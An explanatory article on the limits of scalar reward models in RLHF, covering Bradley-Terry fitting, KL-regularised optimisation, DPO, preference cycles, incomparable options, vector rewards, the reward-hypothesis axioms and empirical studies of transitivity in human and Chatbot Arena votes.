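# Limits of Scalar Reward Models: What One Score Cannot Say About Human Preferences, and Why It Depends on the Responses Compared

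## What is a reward model, and how is it trained and used?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which is higher for responses that people tend to prefer. It is the central part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the main methods for turning a language model that only continues text into an assistant. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earned high numbers. In a video game, that number can be the score. A summary or a piece of advice comes with no score, and hand-written scoring rules often reward behaviour that tends to accompany success rather than success itself, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). RLHF instead trains the reward model on human judgments, most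 often choices between two responses.

Ernst Zermelo introduced the statistical model behind reward models in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). When Bradley reviewed the field in *Paired Comparisons*, the most notable uses of paired comparisons were in food technology, marketing research and sport. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the model to deep reinforcement learning, using human choices between clips one or two seconds long to train agents that controlled simulated robots and played Atari games. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, and annotators preferred the output of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter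 model to that of the 175-billion-parameter original.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. The online textbook RLHF Book places it alongside supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Preference tuning still relies mainly on Bradley-Terry reward models.

### One prompt, two responses

Nathan Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course, where the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B says something about light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff".

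Both responses come from a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. An annotator sees the two side by side and picks A. The developers fit a reward model to many thousands of such choices. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The language model then answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer in place of the annotators, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (classically proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the language model to produce answers that score higher. The language model being trained this way is called the policy, written π, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

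To save effort, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses at a time. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Their reward-model data covered 33,000 prompts, and the final stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

Annotators often indicate more than which option they prefer, but researchers discard most of this extra information before training the reward model. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert describes scales with as many as eight grades of preference and reports that almost everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected". Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as incomparable, but left those pairs out of the data.

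### From choices to scores

Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, or r(y) when the prompt is fixed. The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that the probability of a randomly chosen person preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo points giving an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

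Fitting means choosing scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, with y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one, the loss is

−log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)),

and training minimises its average over the data. Suppose the model currently scores A one point above B. If the annotator picks A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator picks B, it is 1.31, and the update pushes the two scores towards each other, more forcefully the more confident the wrong prediction was.

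Suppose 100 people judge this pair and 73 choose A. The average loss is smallest when σ(gap) = 0.73, which puts the gap at about 1. When a pair is fitted in isolation, the gap is the logarithm of the odds that people choose A. It does not show why the other 27 chose B. They may have been careless or wanted a breezier answer. Such splits are common. The annotators who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally contested, that rate would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16 and a gap of about 1.6.

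The logistic curve also implies that raters' mistakes vanish as the gap between the two scores grows, but human raters make mistakes at some constant rate, however obvious the answer. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters choose at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.

Because the formula uses only the difference between two scores, scores of 1 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 101 and 100. The constant added to the scores can differ from prompt to prompt, since annotators compare only responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent when their difference depends only on the prompt, and proves that equivalent functions predict the same choices and lead to the same optimal policy. So if an answer to a question about the sky scores 5 and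 a poem written for a different prompt scores 2, the scores are no evidence that the answer is better than the poem. Developers set the zero wherever it is convenient. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged 0. The scale of the scores is not arbitrary, however, because doubling every score changes a predicted probability of 73% to 88%.

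### From scores to a policy

It would be simplest to train the policy to produce whatever scores highest. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons against it: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those in its training data, and an unrestrained policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The standard objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the fine-tuned model from which training starts:

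maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on responses that are rare under π_ref. The weight λ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

This problem has an exact solution:

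π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, call this distribution q. A little algebra turns the objective into λ log Z − λ · KL(π ‖ q). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when π equals q. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, calls the solution a "reward-tilted reference": take the old probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, and rescale.

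We can extend the sky example with a response C that is accurate like A but clearer. If the reference policy mostly produces the vague answer B, scores of 0, 1 and 2 give the following optimal policies.

| | B (score 0) | A (score 1) | C (score 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| λ = 2 | 44% | 36% | 20% |
| λ = 1 | 28% | 38% | 34% |
| λ = 0.5 | 7% | 27% | 66% |
| λ = 0.1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

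For λ = 1, the weights are 0.6 · 1 = 0.60 for B, 0.3 · 2.72 = 0.82 for A and 0.1 · 7.39 = 0.74 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 2.15, gives the row in the table. A policy that always produces C has an average score of 2 but a divergence of log 10, or 2.30, so its net value is −0.30, compared with 0.50 for the unchanged reference policy and 0.77 for the optimal policy. A response with probability zero under π_ref stays at zero whatever its score.

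The table also shows that the results depend heavily on λ. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn that strong optimisation can magnify reward errors that look minor during fitting. An error of 0.3 in the score gap between two responses changes their odds by a factor of 1.35 at λ = 1 and 20 at λ = 0.1.

Actual training only approximates this solution. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most RLHF implementations still include the KL penalty as of 2026, but that the recipes for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 omit it. Lambert connects the change to the spread of rewards that a program can verify, which are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models. The formula therefore describes classic preference tuning better than it describes the training of models for long tasks with tools.

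### The same fit without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It rests on reading the solution above backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(y) = λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ log Z.

Z depends on the prompt but is the same for every response to it, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves

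−log σ( λ log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − λ log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) ),

which contains only the policy and the reference policy. Developers can minimise it directly on the recorded comparisons. (The original paper writes β where λ stands here.)

In the table, at λ = 1, C rose from 10% to 34.3%, a log ratio of 1.23, and B fell from 60% to 27.9%, a log ratio of −0.77. The difference is 2, which matches the original score gap. A policy and its reference therefore determine a score for every response, with the arbitrary constant already fixed. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that rewards written this way can represent any preferences the Bradley-Terry model allows. In their summarisation test, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. DPO is therefore a practical shortcut, but it still cannot represent preferences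 that a single score cannot express.

### Three distributions over responses

The three distributions over responses introduced so far are easy to confuse because they are often versions of one language model. The sampling distribution μ supplied the responses that annotators compared. It appears in the fitting loss, which, with unlimited data and both responses drawn from μ, is the average of −P(y ≻ y') · log σ(r(y) − r(y')) over such pairs. The reference policy π_ref appears only in the KL penalty. The trained policy π appears in the expected score, since the reward model grades the responses π currently produces.

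Textbook accounts often let μ and π_ref coincide. The published experiments are less tidy.

| | Compared responses came from | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | the policy in training, with new clips as it changed | none |
| Ouyang and colleagues | mostly supervised models, some PPO-trained ones | GPT-3 fine-tuned on demonstrations |
| Rafailov and colleagues, summaries | a different but similarly trained model | GPT-J fine-tuned on human summaries |
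| Rafailov and colleagues, dialogue | a large, unidentified language model | Pythia-2.8B fine-tuned on the preferred responses |

In the dialogue experiment, the developers had no access to the model that generated the compared responses, so they fine-tuned on the preferred responses to bring π_ref closer to μ. Wherever π starts, it changes during training, while μ stays the same unless someone collects new comparisons.

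### Two questions about the score

A reward model's single score has to combine many influences on people's choices. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with the annotator's culture and the layout of the annotation form. The score also has to account for disagreement between annotators. Standard practice, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. Fang and colleagues count 45 pairs among ten responses to one prompt, each with its own choice probability, while the Bradley-Terry model has nine free numbers with which to match them. Whether this simplification does harm depends on how regular human preferences are, and some researchers would rather drop the score and model each pair directly.

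The scores can depend on the sampling distribution μ as well as on people's preferences. If the Bradley-Terry assumption held exactly, any μ would lead to the same scores up to a constant, given enough comparisons linking all the responses and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. When the assumption fails, no set of scores matches every pair, so training has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others. Pairs that are more common under μ count for more, so two teams could ask the same people about the same responses and still get different scores if they showed the pairs in different proportions.

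## Which preferences can a single score not represent?

Simple addition settles whether any set of scores can match people's choices exactly. Write ℓ(A, B) for the log-odds of a pair, log(P(A ≻ B) / P(B ≻ A)), which is positive when a majority prefers A. Under the Bradley-Terry model ℓ(A, B) = r(A) − r(B), so for any three responses

ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = r(A) − r(B) + r(B) − r(C) + r(C) − r(A) = 0.

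The converse also holds. Suppose the sum is zero for every triple. Give one response, C, a score of 0, and give every other response its log-odds against C. Then for any A and B,

ℓ(A, B) = −ℓ(B, C) − ℓ(C, A) = ℓ(A, C) − ℓ(B, C) = r(A) − r(B),

and the scores reproduce every choice probability. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, prove this for Elo ratings, which use the same formula. The test requires probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. If annotators compared only some of the pairs, the log-odds must also sum to zero around longer loops. With ten responses and every pair compared, there are 36 independent conditions, one for each triple that includes C.

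Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. Each preference has log-odds of about 1. If log-odds equal differences in score, the log-odds for A over C must be about 2, so about 88% of people should prefer A to C. If only 80% do, no set of scores fits all three percentages, even though the majorities consistently rank A above B and B above C.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example of majority preferences that no ranking can match. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each preference has log-odds of log 2, so the log-odds around the cycle sum to 3·log 2, or about 2.08. When the three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637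 for a model that predicted the true probabilities.

A larger network would not close this gap. In the same example, a network that cannot tell A from C has to give them the same score, but even a network that distinguishes all three responses cannot represent the cycle with one score per response. Dong and colleagues prove that the extra loss is at least proportional to a weighted average of the squared cycle sums, if the model's predictions are no more lopsided than the true probabilities.

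Balduzzi and colleagues also show how to split any table of log-odds into a part that scores can express and a cyclic remainder. Each player's score is its average log-odds against all the players. The researchers found a cycle among Go programs. AlphaGo with its value network beat AlphaGo with its policy network 70% of the time, the policy-network version always beat the program Zen, and Zen beat the value-network version 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings.

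### Between exact odds and no order at all

Statisticians have named several conditions weaker than Bradley-Terry, and *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) arranges them in a nested hierarchy. In the table, A ranks above B and B above C, except in the last row, where no ranking exists. Each condition allows all the preferences that the rows above it allow, and each example violates the stricter conditions in those rows.

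| Condition | What it requires | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Log-odds add up | 73% | 73% | 88% |
| Some score-difference curve | Probability rises with the score gap, on any fixed curve | 84% | 84% | 98% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | A over C is at least the larger of the other two | (see below) | | |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | A over C is at least the smaller of the other two | 55% | 90% | 60% |
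| Weak stochastic transitivity | A over C is at least 50% | 70% | 70% | 55% |
| No condition | Cycles allowed | 67% | 67% | 33% |

The 84% example comes from the Thurstone model, which uses the cumulative curve of the normal distribution instead of Bradley-Terry's logistic curve. Thurstone gives 98% for A over C, where Bradley-Terry would give 97%. A developer could fix such a small mismatch by changing the curve.

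Even when preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, changing the curve does not always make a single score fit them. For example, people might choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 65%, C over D 60%, A over C 75%, B over D 80% and A over D 85%. Since 70% exceeds 60%, the score gap between A and B must be larger than the gap between C and D. Adding the gap between B and C to both makes the gap between A and C larger than the gap between B and D. But people choose A over C less often than B over D, so no rising curve can fit these preferences.

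The problem can arise with only three responses, as when people choose A over B 55% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. A scores higher than B, so its lead over C must be at least as large as B's. If a larger lead means a response is chosen more often, people should choose A over C at least 90% of the time, but only 60% do. This could happen if B and C are the same explanation with and without an error, while A takes a different approach that divides readers. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C still give the right order.

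Whether a score "represents" these preferences therefore depends on what the developer wants from it. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) require only that the response a majority prefers get the higher score. Leaving ties aside, a reward model can meet this standard if and only if there is no preference cycle. The zero-sum test is much stricter because the scores must give the right probabilities as well as the right order.

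Training may not find a correctly ordered score even when one exists. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) studies three players with a clear order, where the best player narrowly beats both of the others and the middle player easily beats the weakest. For a wide range of win rates, the fitted Elo score ranks the middle player first. In the 55%, 90%, 60% example, the fitted order of A and B depends on how often annotators saw each pair.

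### How consistent people form an inconsistent group

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each person's choices are consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives a table in which three people each score three responses and always choose the response with the higher score.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
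| Response B | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Response C | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 2 and 3 prefer B to C, and persons 1 and 2 prefer C to A. These two-thirds majorities form exactly the cycle above, even though a score can represent each person's preferences perfectly. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox of majority voting in the eighteenth century. How often it arises among real annotators is an empirical question, but Liu and colleagues prove that, under one model of how people rank responses, cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows.

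The same table can describe one person if the columns stand for accuracy, brevity and warmth. An annotator who picks whichever response wins on two of the three criteria prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The people in the table above make no mistakes. Suppose instead that each person follows the Bradley-Terry model, with the numbers in the table as scores. Persons 1 and 3 then each pick A over B 73% of the time, and person 2 does so 12% of the time, for an average of 52.7%. The other two majorities are also 52.7%, so the cycle remains, but with smaller majorities.

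Even without a cycle, a mixture of people who each follow Bradley-Terry generally does not follow it. Suppose half the population prefers A to B 75% of the time, B to C 75% of the time and A to C 90% of the time, which fits Bradley-Terry exactly. The other half is indifferent and picks at random. Pooling them gives 62.5%, 62.5% and 70%, but under Bradley-Terry the first two percentages imply 73.5% for the last pair. The mismatch arises because the logistic function is curved, so averaging probabilities is different from averaging scores.

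*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) explains that a group can choose one response more often even though the other has a higher average score. If three people in four score A one point above B, and the fourth scores B five points above A, the group picks A 55% of the time, but B's average score is half a point higher.

A single score can also fail when people agree about which responses are better. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that if people share one true reward but pay more attention to some pairs than to others, the cycle sums are generally nonzero. Suppose the true scores are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. If annotators skim the comparison between A and B, so that their sharpness β is 0.5 there and 1 elsewhere, the log-odds around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.5 + 1 − 2 = −0.5.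 If attention dropped equally for every pair, the sum would stay at zero because all the scores would shrink by the same factor. A consistent preference for concise answers would also leave the sum at zero, because a score can include it as a bonus for each concise response.

A good fit is also weaker evidence about people's preferences than it may seem. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), comparison data have an exact Bradley-Terry form if and only if there is a positive function h such that, for every compared pair, the number of wins for y over y' divided by the number of wins for y' over y equals h(y)/h(y'). Developers can meet this condition by drawing every "chosen" response from a good generator G and every "rejected" response from a bad generator B. The ratio is then G(y)B(y') / (G(y')B(y)), which equals h(y)/h(y') when h = G/B.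 A reward model can therefore fit the data perfectly even if no person has compared any responses.

### Options that people cannot compare

The examples so far assume that people comparing two responses either prefer one or are indifferent. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this is often false. For example, someone may have to choose between staying in a democratic country where they face a severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The options may be good and bad in such different ways that the person neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap.

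A small improvement to one option can distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. If a person is indifferent between staying and leaving, an extra hundred dollars for leaving should make them prefer to leave. With a preferential gap, the person prefers leaving with the money to leaving without it, but may still have no preference between leaving with the money and staying. No score can represent this pattern. If staying and leaving have equal scores, leaving with the money must score higher than staying, because it scores higher than leaving without the money. If their scores are unequal, they imply a preference between staying and leaving that the person doesn't have.

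Preference data usually does not show when responses are incomparable, because annotators have to choose. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that a forced choice between incomparable options can make a fully rational person look error-prone. If the recorded choices split evenly between two responses, the annotators may be indifferent or divided, or they may have picked arbitrarily because they could not compare the responses. The fitted reward gap is zero in all three cases. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) concludes that when a choice is hard because a person has no preference, preference data cannot reveal that person's values.

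One practical defense of a single score is that an assistant must produce some response, and the score gives it a way to choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that much of a reward function's value comes from being compact, and that a long list of comparisons would give little guidance in new situations. But they treat a utility function as an approximation at best and suggest richer representations that can flag a hard choice. Flagging matters most when the assistant could ask the user or lay out the options. When two phrasings of a weather report are hard to compare, an arbitrary choice does little harm.

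### Several values in one number

The dispute over scalar reward extends beyond language models. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising reward could account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They acknowledged that agents often have several objectives, but held that one reward can represent a weighted combination of them. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues replied that maximising a weighted sum cannot produce every sensible compromise.

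Suppose response A scores 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 and 4. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10 − 10w and 4. For any w, A or B totals at least 5, so no weights select C, even though a user might well find it the only acceptable response. C lies on a concave part of the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option beats on one objective without losing on another.

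No weighted sum of the two ratings selects C in this example, but other scores can. Scoring each response by the lower of its two ratings, for instance, gives A and B a score of 0 and C a score of 4. A neural reward model can learn such a rule because it isn't restricted to adding up separate objectives. The objection is stronger when the goal concerns a policy's average behaviour. A policy that produces A half the time and B half the time averages 5 on both ratings, so someone who wants the lower average to be as high as possible prefers it to a policy that always produces C. No score for single responses can make a mixture of A and B better than both of them, because a mixture's expected score always lies between the scores of its parts.

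Vamplew and colleagues also point to lexicographic orderings, in which one value, such as safety, has absolute priority and another, such as helpfulness, only breaks ties. If both values vary continuously, no real-valued score can represent the ordering. For a finite list of responses, however, a large enough weight on safety gives the right order. This weighting can still fail when outcomes are uncertain, because a finite weight implies that a large enough gain in helpfulness can compensate for some small chance of an unsafe response.

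A single score also loses information even when it ranks everything correctly. A total of 6 does not show whether the points came from accuracy or charm. If the developer later decides that accuracy matters more, they can reweight a vector of separate ratings, but they cannot recover those ratings from a single score. Vamplew and colleagues regard this flexibility as a major advantage of vector rewards, and describe scalar reward as the special case with one component.

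### When one number is enough

The case for scalars has its own exact theorem. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, examine Richard Sutton's proposal that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. They start with an agent that has preferences over lotteries, meaning probability distributions over possible histories, and use four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

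- Completeness: for any A and B, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

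An agent's preferences meet all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the agent does. The function is unique up to the choice of zero point and unit. One number per response is then enough to represent the agent's preferences, even if they reflect many values.

Bowling and colleagues needed a fifth axiom for rewards that arrive step by step and depend only on the latest step. They call it temporal γ-indifference. Let γ, between 0 and 1, be a discount attached to some step t. The agent must be indifferent between two lotteries:

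- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise B alone;
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise A alone.

With γ = 1, this means that when a coin flip decides between two histories, the agent does not care which of them would have the extra step added at the start. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms together are necessary and sufficient for a step-by-step reward with discounts, and they provide a version of the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean. The fifth axiom matters less for ordinary reward models, which can read a whole response before scoring it, than for agents that receive a reward after each action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are tasks no such reward can express. In one of its examples, an agent must take different actions in two situations but may choose which action goes with which situation.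 Bowling and colleagues trace this example to a violation of the fifth axiom.

The axioms make it possible to locate each failure.

| Preferences | What they violate |
|---|---|
| A over B 55%, B over C 90%, A over C 60% | None of the axioms, only the Bradley-Terry formula |
| A majority cycle | Transitivity |
| A pool of people who each follow Bradley-Terry | The Bradley-Terry formula, and transitivity if the pool forms a cycle |
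| Options that people cannot compare | Completeness |
| Wanting the lower of two average ratings to be high | Independence |
| Absolute priority for safety | Continuity |
| A cap on the average rate of unsafe responses | Independence and continuity |

The 55%, 90%, 60% example violates no axiom because the axioms concern which option an agent prefers, while Bradley-Terry also predicts how often people will choose that option. A person with a valid utility function can fail the zero-sum test by considering some comparisons more carefully than others.

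Safety requirements are often stated as caps. Suppose a developer wants the most helpful policy whose responses are unsafe at most 1% of the time on average. Policy X has helpfulness 9 but is unsafe 2% of the time, and policy Y has helpfulness 5 and is never unsafe. The developer prefers Y because X exceeds the cap. Suppose each policy is then mixed half and half with one that always refuses, which is safe and has helpfulness 0. The mixture with X has helpfulness 4.5 and is unsafe 1% of the time, while the mixture with Y has helpfulness 2.5 and is never unsafe. Both meet the cap, so the developer now prefers the mixture with X, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that such constraints can also violate continuity.

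A defender of scalar rewards can reasonably say that cyclic preferences among three summaries are mistakes, which a sensible agent would revise. This defence is less convincing for incomplete preferences, because people with a preferential gap need not be making any mistake. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that accepting the reward hypothesis means accepting only goals without incomparable or incommensurable values.

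The theorem also covers only agents that rank policies by expected utility. Ranking policies by win rate can create a cycle even when everyone ranks the responses the same way. In another example from Munos and colleagues, the responses are the numbers 1 to 9, and everyone prefers the higher number. The first policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, the second from 1, 6 and 8, and the third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

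The theorem applies to a group only if someone's preferences meet the axioms. The majority's preferences may not, but the developer's might. Bowling and colleagues extend their result to cases where a designer's goals determine the agent's reward. A designer who wants the highest average utility can give every response a single score, however much the annotators disagree, though that score need not match what a reward model learns from the annotators' choices. In the three-person table, if the numbers measure utility in comparable units, each response has an average utility of 5, even though the majority preferences form a cycle.

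## How often do real preferences break these conditions?

The best-known evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences comes from an experiment the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. Eight students chose between five gambles. Each student saw all ten pairs 20 times, with other choices in between to stop them from repeating remembered answers. Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it in most of the 20 trials, and he reported that some students' preferences formed cycles.

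Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over twenty years, but fewer than 25 of a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne. Iverson and Falmagne applied the correct statistical test and concluded that only one of Tversky's violations of transitivity was significant. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, trace the controversy to Tversky's analysis, which did not allow each participant to have a different true order of preference.

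Regenwetter and colleagues also object to counting majorities at all. In their example, a student repeatedly offers his advisor a choice of two meeting places. She always picks the one closer to where she has just taught, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days, so she has a consistent ranking on any given day. Across all the days, though, she picks the alumni center over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two thirds of the time, which makes her choices look cyclic.

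If a person always chooses from some consistent ranking, but the ranking can change from one occasion to the next, the choice probabilities must satisfy

P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) − P(A ≻ C) ≤ 1.

Suppose someone picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. The rankings behind those choices must put A above B and B above C, and therefore A above C, at least 80% of the time. Choosing A over C only 70% of the time would break the rule, even though the majorities form no cycle. The advisor's choices satisfy the rule exactly, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1.

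Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to 107 data sets that pooled choices across participants, many from studies designed to produce cycles. The observed proportions broke the rule in 12 data sets, and the violation was statistically significant in four. Those four are 3.7% of the total, less than the 5% that chance alone could produce at the significance level used. They reached a similar conclusion about studies in which one person made the same choices repeatedly.

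However, the test can miss real cycles. A person who follows the cycle A over B over C over A half the time, and the reverse cycle the other half, picks each option 50% of the time in every pair. These choices pass the test even though the person's preferences are cyclic every time. The test also assumes that a person's repeated choices are independent draws from a mixture of preferences. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts this assumption with a rival approach. An earlier Bayesian comparison by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson (2005) favoured Tversky's conclusion but did not include the mixture model.

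Clear cycles within one person seem to be rare, at least for gambles and similar options. This gives reward models only limited support, because the advisor's choices count as transitive in this literature yet have the same two-thirds cycle that no single score can represent. If annotators' standards shift with their mood or the last answer they read, the pooled data can be inconsistent even if each judgment is consistent.

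### Cycles in a panel of annotators

For groups, the most striking theoretical result is the theorem by Liu and colleagues that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. It assumes that at least three annotators each draw a strict ranking of all n responses, independently of one another. In the simplest version every ranking is equally likely, an assumption known as impartial culture. The probability of at least one majority cycle is then at least

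1 − c₁ exp(−c₂ n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

Three annotators ranking three responses at random can produce 216 combinations of rankings, of which 12, or 5.6%, give a cyclic majority preference. Ten responses contain 120 sets of three, so on average 6.7 of those sets are cyclic. With more responses, a cycle somewhere becomes very hard to avoid, but the expected share of cyclic sets stays at 5.6%. Whether a cycle exists is therefore a poor measure of how badly a score fits. Regenwetter and colleagues make a related point about counting cycles: reversing one pair in a consistent ranking of 102 items can create one three-item cycle or 100, depending on the pair.

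Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to the Luce model, which allows some responses to be better than others. Each response has a positive weight. An annotator ranks the responses from best to worst by repeatedly picking one from those that remain, with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed positive bounds however many responses there are, so a long list must contain many responses of nearly equal quality.

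Under this model, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator ranks y above y' is w(y) / (w(y) + w(y')), where w is a response's weight. This is the Bradley-Terry model with score log w. The annotator population therefore has no cycles, and one score per response gives its choice probabilities exactly. The cycles arise because a small panel is a noisy sample of that population. If the number of responses stays fixed and their weights all differ, adding annotators makes the cycles disappear. The theorem concerns a growing list of responses, although Dong and colleagues describe it as a result about a growing pool of annotators. It is a serious obstacle to matching every majority in a small panel, but a much weaker one to predicting what the next person will choose.

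Real annotators resemble neither version closely. Under impartial culture, two annotators would agree on half of all pairs, but the annotators who trained Ouyang and colleagues' model agreed on 72.6%. The Luce model allows more agreement, but it treats every annotator as a random draw from the same weights. People may instead fall into groups with different tastes, such as readers who want a short answer and readers who want every step. Such disagreement can produce cycles that remain no matter how many people take part, as in the three-person table above.

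Liu and colleagues also simulated random mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses, for a population of any size, and about 6% were cyclic. That figure assumes all mixtures are equally likely, which is convenient but isn't a finding about people. They also note that annotators usually rank only a few responses.

### What human votes show

Most preference datasets cannot be used to measure directly how often real preferences break these conditions. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that annotators typically compare each response only once, giving N/2 comparisons for N responses. When each response appears in only one comparison, the data cannot reveal a cycle. Asking one annotator to rank several responses does not help much, because a ranking rules out cycles in that annotator's answers. A direct test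 requires many people to judge every pair among several responses to the same prompt.

Votes on whole models come closer. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* starts with 57,477 of these contests between 64 models. It drops ties and model pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then keeps the largest connected group of models, which leaves 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. It splits the log-odds into a part that scores can express and a cyclic remainder, much as Balduzzi and colleagues did for game-playing programs.

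The cyclic part accounted for 4.2% of the total, measured by weighted squares. Some of this is sampling noise, since even voters who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly would produce small cycles in a finite sample. In 2,000 simulations of such voters, the cyclic part averaged 2.5%, and only 0.8% of the simulations would be expected to match the observed 4.2%. The excess was largest for coding prompts, where judging an answer may take more attention.

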